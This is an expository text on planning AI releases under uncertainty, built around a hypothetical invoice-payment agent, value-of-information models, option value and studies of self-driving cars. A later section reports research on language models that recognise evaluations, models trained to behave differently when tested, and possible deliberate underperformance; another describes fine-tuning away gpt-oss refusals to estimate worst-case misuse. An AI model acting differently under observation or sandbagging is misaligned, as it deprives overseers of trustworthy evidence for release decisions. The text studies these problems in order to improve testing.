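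The map supports starting with small-scale dredging, even though small ships and large-scale dredging last longer. Small-scale dredging costs at most €20,000 a year, compared with €40 million for a fleet of small ships, and the planners can still switch to either of the longer-lasting actions later. If they bought the small ships first, they would spend the money before knowing whether they needed to.

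The invoice firm can draw a similar map in the form of a table.

| First move | Later moves still open | Moves lost or made costly |
|---|---|---|
| Owners approve every payment | Unsupervised payments to known suppliers, then to anyone | Very few |
| The agent pays small bills unsupervised | A higher cap, or a return to approval | A return to approval, once owners have lost the habit of checking |
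| The agent pays all bills unsupervised | A cap on each payment | A return to approval, once customers have dismissed their bookkeepers |
| Other companies run their own copies of the agent | Advice to those companies | Withdrawing the agent or changing its limits |

The signposts on such a map must give warning early enough to prepare the next move before the tipping point. Marchau and colleagues warn that a plan's target may make a poor signpost, because targets often concern extreme events that happen too rarely to reveal a trend. The invoice firm would have this problem if it waited for large thefts. Forged bills that the agent accepts and an owner then rejects are likely to be more common, so a rise in those would give an earlier warning.

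### When to release self-driving cars

The closest study of this kind about an AI system is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked how safe self-driving cars should be before the public can use them. They compared allowing the cars on the road when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

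Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that their model does not predict how the technology will develop. The user supplies assumptions, and the model estimates the deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. The inputs are:

- how much people would drive if there were no self-driving cars, and how safe ordinary cars would become
- when self-driving cars arrive, how widely they spread, and how much extra travel they cause
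- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether cars already sold can receive the improvements

In simplified form, the calculation for one year is:

deaths = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

M is the total number of miles driven, s is the share driven by machines, and h and a are the deaths per mile for human drivers and machines.

Kalra and Groves ran the model through 500 futures built from eight variables, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years, according to the study's text as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives over time*. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

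RAND describes two of the futures in detail. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then spread faster, accounting for 80 per cent of miles driven after 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

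The early cars save few people. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10 per cent safer had driven 5 per cent of the miles that year, they would have prevented about 185 deaths. Cars that were 90 per cent safer and drove 80 per cent of the miles would have prevented nearly 27,000. So nearly all the benefit of releasing the cars early comes later, and only if the early release makes them spread or improve sooner.

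Kalra and Groves assume that it does both. Self-driving software improves largely through experience on the road, and test fleets are too small to gather that experience quickly. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect in a few years with test fleets and simulations, the delay would be short and cause few deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, the two policies led to similar numbers of deaths only in scenarios where safety improved rapidly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

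A more serious gap for anyone planning a release is that the study assumes regulators know exactly how safe the cars are on the first day, as Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. A developer might believe its cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers when they are more dangerous, and it could not drive enough test miles beforehand to rule this out. None of the 500 futures covers that mistake. Koopman and Wagner would still allow release on a reasonable expectation of safety, but only with rigorous engineering and a firm commitment to learn from near misses as well as crashes. They reject the argument that the standard at launch can be low because later updates will fix the faults.

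Kalra's own view was also more cautious than the study's headline result. She told RAND that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and that the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

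The result does not carry over easily to the invoice agent. Unlike the bad weather that self-driving cars face, forgers will study the agent for weaknesses, so they could learn as much from wider use as the firm does. Early release also looks good in the car study partly because human drivers already kill tens of thousands of people a year. The invoice firm would need to know how much bookkeepers already lose to forgers before it could claim that delaying release costs its customers anything.

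### Use in AI governance

Little work applies these methods to AI governance. Publications from 2025 and 2026 include arguments for using them and several related exercises, but apparently no study that tests competing release plans for a frontier model across hundreds of modelled futures.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explicitly argues for robust decision making. Leading AI companies already have internal triggers for stronger safeguards, but each company's triggers cover one type of hazard at a time. For example, it is unclear whether they would apply to a model that copied itself out of its developer's control but could not improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in each one. They might also post bonds, which they would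 lose if they failed to act. The registry would let people compare many organisations' plans, but it would not include calculations of how well those plans work.

Others test plans with people instead of models. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran a crisis exercise four times for *Infinite Potential* (2025), with participants playing senior US security officials during a massive cyberattack. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent acting on its own. The exercise therefore exposed an assumption that the choice of response depended on, much as scenario discovery would, but within a single scenario. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better, because many proposals run into difficulties when someone tries to write one.

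*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) is the nearest computational work. It simulates rules for how much authority an organisation should give an AI system, and tests them with systems that are degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. The preferred rule reduces the system's authority when the evidence about it worsens and can restore it later, as a good series of release gates should. But the rule works by updating probabilities, so its users must first agree on the starting probabilities.

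The analysis is difficult partly because it needs a model. Kalra and Groves could start from known death rates and miles driven, but nobody has comparable figures for the misuse of a new general-purpose AI system. Marchau and colleagues say that the cost of building models already prevents many organisations from using the method, and they call for quicker ways to build rough models from expert judgement. The invoice firm is better placed than most AI developers because it can count bills, payments and losses.

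### Whose futures and whose measure

A critic can object that 500 futures chosen by one team contain only what that team thought of. Practitioners can partly address this by including futures that match the beliefs of rival groups and by having a computer search for counter-examples, as in the climate study. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool, lets the public enter their own assumptions about self-driving cars. These measures reveal neglected combinations of the variables in the model, but they cannot add a variable that everyone left out. The Channel Tunnel's forecasters could have run thousands of futures without finding the low-cost airlines if their model had no variable for them.

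For the same reason, the share of futures in which a plan succeeds is not the probability that it will succeed. If a plan does well in 450 of 500 futures, the other 50 may still be the most likely ones. A result that holds in all 500, like the long-term finding of Kalra and Groves, may hold only because all 500 share an assumption. The objection is sound, so a developer can use the analysis to claim that a plan fails under stated conditions, but not that the plan is safe in general.

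The choice of measure can also hide a preference for caution or for speed. Someone could defend any of three plans in the invoice table as the robust one, depending on the measure they chose. The staged launch is best under Savage's rule. The supervised launch is best if plans are compared only by their worst result, because it never earns less than $100,000. The open launch is best if the winner is the plan that comes first in the most futures, because it does so in two of the four.

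A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz makes the preference visible. It gives each plan a score:

score = α × best result + (1 − α) × worst result

The number α ranges from 0, for someone who considers only the worst case, to 1, for someone who considers only the best. With the invoice figures, the supervised launch scores highest if α is below about 0.13, the staged launch if α is between about 0.13 and 0.68, and the open launch if α is higher.

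The choice of whose losses to count can matter even more. Suppose the open launch costs customers $1.1 million when forgers are quick and owners trusting, and the firm leaves this loss out because others bear it. The result in that future rises from a loss of $600,000 to a gain of $500,000. That change alone would make Savage's rule favour the open launch. A single total of everyone's losses can also hide who bears them. Koopman and Wagner note that a fair target for self-driving cars should consider whether the cars put pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at greater risk, and *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* adds legal and ethical questions to the technical ones.

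Marchau and colleagues accept that no measure of robustness is always best, and they often include the choice of measure in the first step, when the parties frame the decision. The invoice firm could agree on a measure with its customers and their banks before anyone runs the model. If they can't agree, the firm can publish how the plans rank under each measure, so that a bank can see whether the firm's preferred plan ranks first only when the bank's losses are ignored.

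## Which information to gather first

The invoice firm has more questions about its agent than it can answer before launch. It could interview shop owners, send the agent thousands of fake bills or pay consultants to study the banks. All of this takes money and time, and some of the answers would not change what the firm does next. Decision analysts compare such questions by their value of information, which is the expected gain from learning the answer before deciding rather than deciding now.

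### What an answer is worth

The decision analyst Ronald Howard showed how to calculate this value in a 1966 article, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The most that a decision-maker should pay is the value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = E[maxₐ u(a, x)] − maxₐ E[u(a, x)]

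Here *a* is an action, *x* is the unknown, and u(*a*, *x*) is the result of taking action *a* when the unknown has value *x*. E is the average over the possible values of *x*, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the decision-maker learns *x* and then picks the best action. In the second, the decision-maker has to pick one action without knowing *x*. If the same action is best for every *x*, the two terms are equal and learning *x* has no value.

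Surveys and safety tests are less reliable than a clairvoyant. A test produces a result, *y*, that makes some values of x more likely and others less so. Its value is:

value of imperfect information = E[maxₐ E[u(a, x) | y]] − maxₐ E[u(a, x)]

The inner average uses probabilities revised in light of y, and the outer average covers all the results the test might give. The value of the test can never exceed the value of perfect information about x. Howard therefore treated the clairvoyant's fee as an upper limit on what any study is worth, which lets a firm reject an overpriced study before anyone has designed it.

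In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from $0 to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost first would add only about $10,000, while learning the lowest rival bid would add another $281,000. The rival's bid is only twice as uncertain as the company's cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company could then bid just below its rival or decline to bid. A planner who studies whatever seems most uncertain can therefore spend money on the wrong question.

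### Demand or forgery

Suppose the invoice firm is considering a national launch. It adds up the gains and losses to itself and its customers over several years, in millions of dollars.

| | Agent resists forgeries | Agent is easily fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Owners let the agent pay unsupervised | +30 | −60 |
| Owners insist on approving payments | −10 | −10 |

If the firm does not launch, it gains and loses nothing. It puts the chance that owners will delegate, meaning that they let the agent pay unsupervised, at 0.5. The chance that the agent is easily fooled is q. The two are independent, so learning about one does not change the odds of the other, although the size of the loss depends on both. The expected result of launching without further study is:

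0.5 × [30(1 − q) − 60q] − 0.5 × 10 = 10 − 45q

This is positive when q is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent. In that range the firm would launch without further information, so an answer is useful only if it leads the firm to cancel a bad launch. If the firm first finds out whether owners will delegate, there is a one-half chance that they won't, and cancelling then avoids a loss of 10. The demand question is therefore worth 5. If the firm instead finds out whether the agent is easily fooled, there is a probability q that it is, and cancelling then avoids an average loss of 35, midway between 60 and 10. The forgery question is therefore worth 35q, which is more than the demand question is worth when q exceeds 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

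When q is above 2/9, the firm would launch only if it received good news. If it learned that the agent resists forgeries, a launch would be worth 10 on average, so answering the forgery question is worth 10(1 − q). Learning that owners will delegate would justify a launch only if q is below 1/3. At q = 0.4, a launch loses 6 on average even if owners are certain to delegate. The firm would then stay out whatever the result of a demand survey, so the survey is worth nothing.

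| q | Launch without study | Value of the demand answer | Value of the forgery answer | Value of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.3 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | −8 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Having both answers can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. At q = 0.1 it is worth slightly less, because either answer alone would prevent a launch that would fail on both counts. At q = 0.4 it is worth more, because the firm would launch once it knew that the agent resists forgeries, and a survey that could prevent a launch to reluctant owners would then be worth 5. A question that has no value now may therefore become worth asking after another is answered.

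As with the choice of launch plan, the firm only needs to know whether q is above or below 1/7, so specialists whose estimates run from 20 to 60 per cent should all want to study forgery first. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, apply the same idea to companies deciding which language model should do which kind of work. They find the best choice using the current estimates, then repeat the calculation with the figures least favourable to that choice that the evidence allows. If the choice stays the same, the company can stop measuring. If it changes, only the figures on which the two answers differ are worth more study. With the measurement error they found in real data, however, the choice stayed the same in only one of 210 cases. A planner should check whether the range of estimates falls on one side of the threshold, but can't assume that it will.

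The threshold depends on the other figures. If the firm thought owners had a 70 per cent chance of delegating, the threshold would fall from 1/7 to 1/15, since more owners would be exposed to forgers. It also depends on whose losses the firm counts. Suppose customers would bear 40 of the 60 million lost when they delegate to an easily fooled agent. A firm that counted only its own 20 million would get a threshold of 1/3. At q = 0.2, it would study demand even though studying forgery would be better for its customers.

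### Ordering tests when the launch needs both

The calculation so far ranks the questions for a firm that can answer only one before it decides. Often the firm can afford to answer both, and will launch only if the agent passes a demand test and a forgery test. The order of the tests then affects only how much the firm spends, because it can skip the second test if the agent fails the first.

Call the tests A and B. Each has a cost, *c*, and a chance of stopping the project, *s*. The expected cost of each order is:

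A first: c_A + (1 − s_A) × c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − s_B) × c_A

Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when:

c_A / s_A < c_B / s_B

The firm divides the cost of each test by its chance of stopping the project and starts with the lowest ratio. The rule also works for longer lists, because swapping two neighbouring tests that are in the wrong order lowers the expected cost without affecting the tests before or after them. The planner can keep swapping until the whole list is in order. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) uses this argument for the related problem of finding the one faulty part in a broken machine. Three researchers working on different problems discovered the rule independently between 1960 and 1969, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021).

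Suppose the demand test costs $0.5 million and stops the project half the time, while the forgery test costs $0.4 million and stops it a fifth of the time. The ratio of cost to probability of stopping is 1 for demand and 2 for forgery, so a firm that requires both answers should test demand first, even though that test is more expensive. The expected cost is $0.7 million in that order and $0.8 million in the other. If the firm could buy only one answer, however, it should choose forgery, which is worth more at q = 0.2, as the table above shows.

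The saving can disappear once the firm counts harm to customers. The firm might be able to measure demand only by letting real businesses use the agent, and forgers might rob some of them. If the expected harm is *h* million dollars, the demand test costs 0.5 + *h* million dollars in total, and its ratio is (0.5 + *h*) / 0.5. This exceeds 2, the ratio for the forgery test, when *h* is above 0.5. The demand test therefore goes first unless the expected harm to customers exceeds $500,000.

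That threshold applies only if the live trial would be just as harmful after the agent had passed the forgery test. If the forgery test would stop every harmful agent, running it first prevents all the harm, and the threshold falls to $100,000. With a one-in-five chance that the agent is easily fooled, expected harm reaches $100,000 if such an agent would cost the trial's customers $500,000. The firm could keep the harm below that level with a low cap on payments, or it could test forgery first, at an extra cost of $100,000.

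The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful here because owners who hear that forged bills fool the agent will be less willing to delegate. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews twenty years of work on such complications. When the results can depend on each other in any way, finding the best order is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always solves it. For two or three tests, a planner can still compare every order by hand. The review also covers tests that share a set-up cost when they run as a batch. A single trial with a few dozen businesses might answer both of the firm's questions for little more than it would cost to answer one.

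Another assumption is that a test reveals a failure only when it ends. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning research projects, compares a 30-minute task that has a 10 per cent chance of failing with a four-hour task that has a 60 per cent chance. The short task should go first if failures appear only at the end, but the long one should go first if they can appear at any moment, because if it fails, the researcher will probably find out well before the four hours are up. The firm could likewise abandon its forgery test after a hundred fake bills if the agent had already paid thirty of them, so a failed test would on average cost less than its full budget.

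The essay also recommends making a quick check of every part of a project before finishing any of them. People tend to start with the easiest part, then hit a problem in the hardest part that makes their earlier work useless. The invoice firm could spend a morning forging ten bills by hand before paying for either full test.

### What to settle before an irreversible step

Few developers can estimate the value of answering every question, but they can ask what they would do differently after each possible answer. They can postpone a test if they would act the same way after any result. *From More to Better* (2026), which discusses evaluation of AI products, recommends that every measure have a clear role in a decision. For example, a test that shows a coding agent has trouble with one kind of error can help its developers decide what to fix, while a test for a rare but damaging failure might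 lead them to block a launch even if average quality has improved.

Of the questions that could change a decision, the most urgent are those about steps the developer can't reverse. Setting the wrong price for the invoice agent would mean a few months of poor sales. Letting other companies run their own copies is far harder to undo, and it gives up the option value of waiting to learn more. Some questions can be answered only through use, such as whether owners stop paying attention after six months without an error. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users found it excessively flattering. The firm should leave such questions for a stage in which mistakes are small and reversible.

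| Question about the invoice agent | What the answer could change | When to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Do forged bills easily fool the agent? | Whether to launch at all | Before launch, with fake bills |
| Could a buyer remove the payment cap from its own copy? | Whether to let anyone have a copy | Before handing over the first one |
| Do owners stop checking payments after a few months? | Whether to allow unsupervised payments more widely | During use, with low caps |
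| Will bakeries sign up before hardware shops? | Almost nothing | Whenever it becomes obvious |

Publishing a model's weights is one of the least reversible steps in AI. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and train it further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company investigated before it published the weights of these two models in August 2025. The first question was whether attackers could retrain the larger model to the level OpenAI classifies as "High" for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of openly available models.

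OpenAI would have learned little from testing the model in the form it planned to publish. That version had been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so its score of zero on one set of biology questions did not measure its knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore imitated a capable attacker by training away the refusals and then training versions of the model to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker would have expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

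The retrained model improved in biology but barely in cybersecurity. Overall, it still performed below OpenAI's o3, a closed-weight model that the company had judged to be below the High level. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI considered these findings when it decided to publish.

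The study fits the priorities above because the answer to either question could have changed the decision, and the company could do little to repair a mistake afterwards. Its results were imperfect. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. They did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, which may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last. A developer therefore also has to assess how dangerous the model is in absolute terms.

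Running a study on this scale for every model would be excessive. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how much testing regulators can reasonably demand under the EU's AI Act. They suggest beginning with cheap tests that could rule a danger out. In one such test, evaluators plant a flaw in some software, show a model the relevant code and ask it to exploit the flaw. If the model can't do it with this much help, it is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Success is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, since real attackers get no such hints, so evaluators would then move to more realistic and expensive tests. Mougan and colleagues would weigh each test's burden against the information it provides, which depends partly on how realistic the test is and whether it can detect meaningful changes in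 performance.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. Howard observed that an imperfect clairvoyant might suffer from bad luck, incompetence or "mendacity". He had human sources in mind, but tests of AI models now face a problem like mendacity.

Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and applied it to twelve models. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The twelve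 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, so later models may do better still.

These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked directly, but in ordinary testing nobody asks, and a model may not consider whether it is being tested. Evidence from 2025 suggests that some models do consider this unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent by the end. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all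 distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of real use.

Whether recognition changes behaviour is less settled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes evidence on both sides. In 2025 Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then altered its internal activity during a test, and it behaved as it did with real users. The experiment shows that recognition can control behaviour in a model trained for the purpose. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. This is reassuring about the models they studied, but it does not cover a model that recognises a test without saying so.

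*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic publication for a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In Howard's terms, the evaluator judged that the result would have little or no value to anyone deciding about a release.

The invoice agent shows how the value can vanish. Suppose q is 0.3, so that the firm will launch only after good news. Its fake-bill test stops 80 per cent of easily fooled agents, and mistakenly stops 10 per cent of resistant ones. A resistant agent passes with probability 0.63, and launching it gains 10 on average. An easily fooled one passes with probability 0.06, and launching it loses 35. The test is worth:

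0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 35 = 4.2

Now suppose the agent can spot many of the fake bills and checks them more carefully than real ones. The test then stops only 40 per cent of easily fooled agents. Such an agent passes with probability 0.18, and the value becomes:

0.63 × 10 − 0.18 × 35 = 0

A pass no longer gives the firm any reason to launch, so the test is worth nothing. A perfect answer to the forgery question would still be worth 7 million dollars. The firm should therefore look for a better test of forgery instead of turning to the demand question, since answering that is worth only 1.5 million.

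Sending more fake bills of the same kind will not remove the bias. Khosravi and Huo make this point about biased scoring of language models, where a larger random sample reduces chance error but not the bias. The firm also cannot correct the results by a fixed amount, because the bias can go either way. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it treats the situation as observed, or badly because it treats it as a simulation without real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. That possibility weakens the evidence from the cheap tests that Mougan and colleagues recommend as a first step, since a model that fails to exploit a planted flaw may not have tried.

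One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 that evaluators take real conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that these conversations still carry traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies, even after replacing up to nine messages, so the method does not fully reproduce real use. They recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how easily models recognise the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) proposes using game theory to check whether a safety case based on tests would still hold if the system were behaving strategically.

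The invoice firm could replay last year's real bills, including the forgeries its customers eventually discovered. The agent would then have fewer clues that it was being tested, but it would face only old tricks. To learn how the agent handles new ones, the firm would have to let it process current bills, perhaps with an employee approving every payment so that a mistake cost nobody money.

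## Learning by waiting and learning by release

The invoice firm may learn more about its agent by waiting a few months before releasing it. In that time, criminals may attack a rival's agent, banks may publish their policies and researchers may develop better tests. Waiting costs the firm income, but releasing the agent may do irreversible harm. The better choice depends on whether the firm would learn what it needs to know by waiting, and on whether it could withdraw the agent after release.

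### Irreversible choices

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible decision needs a stricter test than a reversible one. A country that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but it can't clear the forest this year and have it back the next. If people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it lets them decide when they know more. A comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out the value of keeping that choice open, which is called option value.

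Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of when companies should adopt AI, Tewari (2026) summarizes this literature's lesson that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected profit before making an irreversible investment with uncertain returns.

A small example shows how much the option can be worth. A full release earns 10 in each of two periods if the system is harmless. There is a 20 per cent chance that the system is harmful, in which case it still earns 10 in period one but loses 60 in period two. If the firm cannot withdraw the system, releasing it now is worth:

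10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

Suppose the firm will know by period two whether the system is harmful, even if it does nothing. Waiting earns nothing in period one but lets the firm release the system only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The firm should therefore wait, even though immediate release has a positive expected value. But if the firm could withdraw a harmful system before period two, releasing now would be worth 10 + 8 = 18.

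The case for waiting collapses if people can learn the truth only by using the system. After a period of waiting, the firm would know no more than before, and a release in period two would lose 4 on average. It would never release, so waiting is worth 0. The firm has another choice, though. It can make an irreversible release at a tenth of the full scale, and widen it only if the system proves harmless:

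1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8

| First move | The truth emerges with time | The truth emerges only through release |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 0 |
| Full release, irreversible | 6 | 6 |
| A tenth of full scale, irreversible | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Full release, reversible | 18 | 18 |

Option value changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between 17 and 29 per cent. In that range, an irreversible release has a positive expected value, but waiting to learn the truth has a higher one.

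Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even when the average payoff stays the same. If a harmless system earned 20 in period two and a harmful one lost 100, that period's average would still be −4, and an irreversible release now would still be worth 6. But waiting would be worth 16, because the firm could take the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. Tewari proves a general version of this result.

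### How far the example can stretch

These figures rest on three convenient assumptions: a harmful system does no damage in period one, nobody discounts the future, and a small release provides as much information as a large one.

Withdrawing a system does not undo the harm it has already done. If a harmful system lost 60 in period one as well, a full reversible release would be worth 4. That is less than the value of waiting if time alone reveals whether the system is harmful, but more than the value of waiting if only release reveals it. A reversible release at a tenth of the scale would be worth 7.6.

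Discounting favours an early release here, because the harm comes late. If the firm values a dollar in period two at less than about 83 cents today, it will prefer an immediate irreversible release to waiting. Few firms are that impatient over a few months, but a firm that expects to lose its market to a rival may behave as if it is.

The assumption about small releases matters most to anyone planning stages. A tenth-scale release from which the firm learns nothing is worth 0.6, a tenth of a full release's value. Learning the truth adds 7.2, because the firm can then extend a harmless system to everyone else. The small release is therefore worth more than the full one only if it has more than a 75 per cent chance of settling the question. The firm could easily learn from a few dozen bakeries whether owners will delegate payments, but it might learn nothing about organised forgery, since criminals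 may not bother to study an agent with so few customers.

### Models in which time does the teaching

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how quickly society should adopt AI, largely because they assume different kinds of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, a "disaster" that occurs with probability μ. Industries that have already switched may then be unable to switch back.

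In this model nobody learns anything by adopting the technology. People simply become more confident as time passes without a disaster:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming. The paper's numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8 per cent.

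An industry should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back if a disaster happens. The industries where harm would be smallest go first. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If half the industries using the technology could not switch back, and damage ranged from one to five times an industry's output, full adoption would take about 40 years if the new technology improved by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improved by 3.8 per cent.

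Faster progress lengthens the wait because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. A short delay also sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress shortens the wait in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, so their result doesn't support delaying every use of AI.

Unregulated firms in this model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, could profit from disinformation that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this outcome by letting low-harm industries choose freely while barring the others until a set date.

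The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain their inputs are. They defend their assumption about learning by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for a misuse that researchers can demonstrate in a laboratory, but much less plausible for a gradual loss of attention among shop owners. They accept that if early use does teach people something, trying the technology in a few industries first could make sense.

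### Models in which use does the teaching

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that assumption with its opposite. In his two-period model, the chance that a harmful technology reveals its harm equals the share of the economy that uses it. If half of the economy adopts it, there is an even chance of finding out. When adoption is reversible, adopting everywhere at once is worth:

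b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The benefit per period is b, the damage is d, and δ is the weight placed on the second period. With a benefit of 10, damage of 70 and no discounting, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. Without learning, the limit would be 14 per cent. Between 14 and 25 per cent, society should accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it will learn.

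Gans compares early adoption in each case with what a planner would choose if nobody could learn anything. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt on present estimates and pessimistic if they would not.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt more | Optimist adopts less; pessimist adopts more or the same |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimist adopts less; pessimist does the same |

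In this model, a firm learns little from small trials. If the model's learning rule is applied to the irreversible release at a tenth of full scale, a harmful system has only a one-in-ten chance of being detected. If nothing went wrong, the firm could lower its estimated probability of harm only from 20 to about 18 per cent. It would need an estimate below 14 per cent to justify widening the release, so it would stay at a tenth, and the value of the small release would fall from 7.8 to 0.6.

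Few real harms fit either extreme. Gans observes that laboratory work suits products that behave much the same there as in ordinary use, and that pre-screening is already common for drugs and building materials. Laboratory work is less suitable where the harm depends on how people respond to the product. A new social media algorithm might look innocuous in a short test and change behaviour only after wide use.

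Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for trials that teach more than their size would suggest. A developer can release a system to μ₁ users and withdraw it later, and the chance that this trial settles the question is:

π = (μ₁/κ)^α

Certainty requires κ users, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how quickly small trials approach it. When α is close to 0, a planner learns almost everything from even a tiny trial. When α is 0.5, a trial on a tenth of κ has a 32 per cent chance of success. If certainty required the whole market, 32 per cent would be far below the 75 per cent at which the small irreversible release becomes better than the full one. Without even a rough estimate of α, a planner has little basis for choosing the size of a stage.

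Guerreiro and colleagues regard Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as such a trial. They also expect developers to run trials that are too large, or to skip them, because most of the harm falls on other people. Making developers pay for the harm corrects this only if they agree with society about the risk. A developer that is more optimistic than society expects to pay little, so it releases too widely. A regulator could charge optimists more, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to avoid the higher charge.

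In their solution, the regulator first either allows a release or requires a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to permit wider release or order withdrawal. An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) concluded that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, and favoured combining compulsory testing with liability. The later solution suits deep uncertainty better, but it depends on the regulator judging the trial well.

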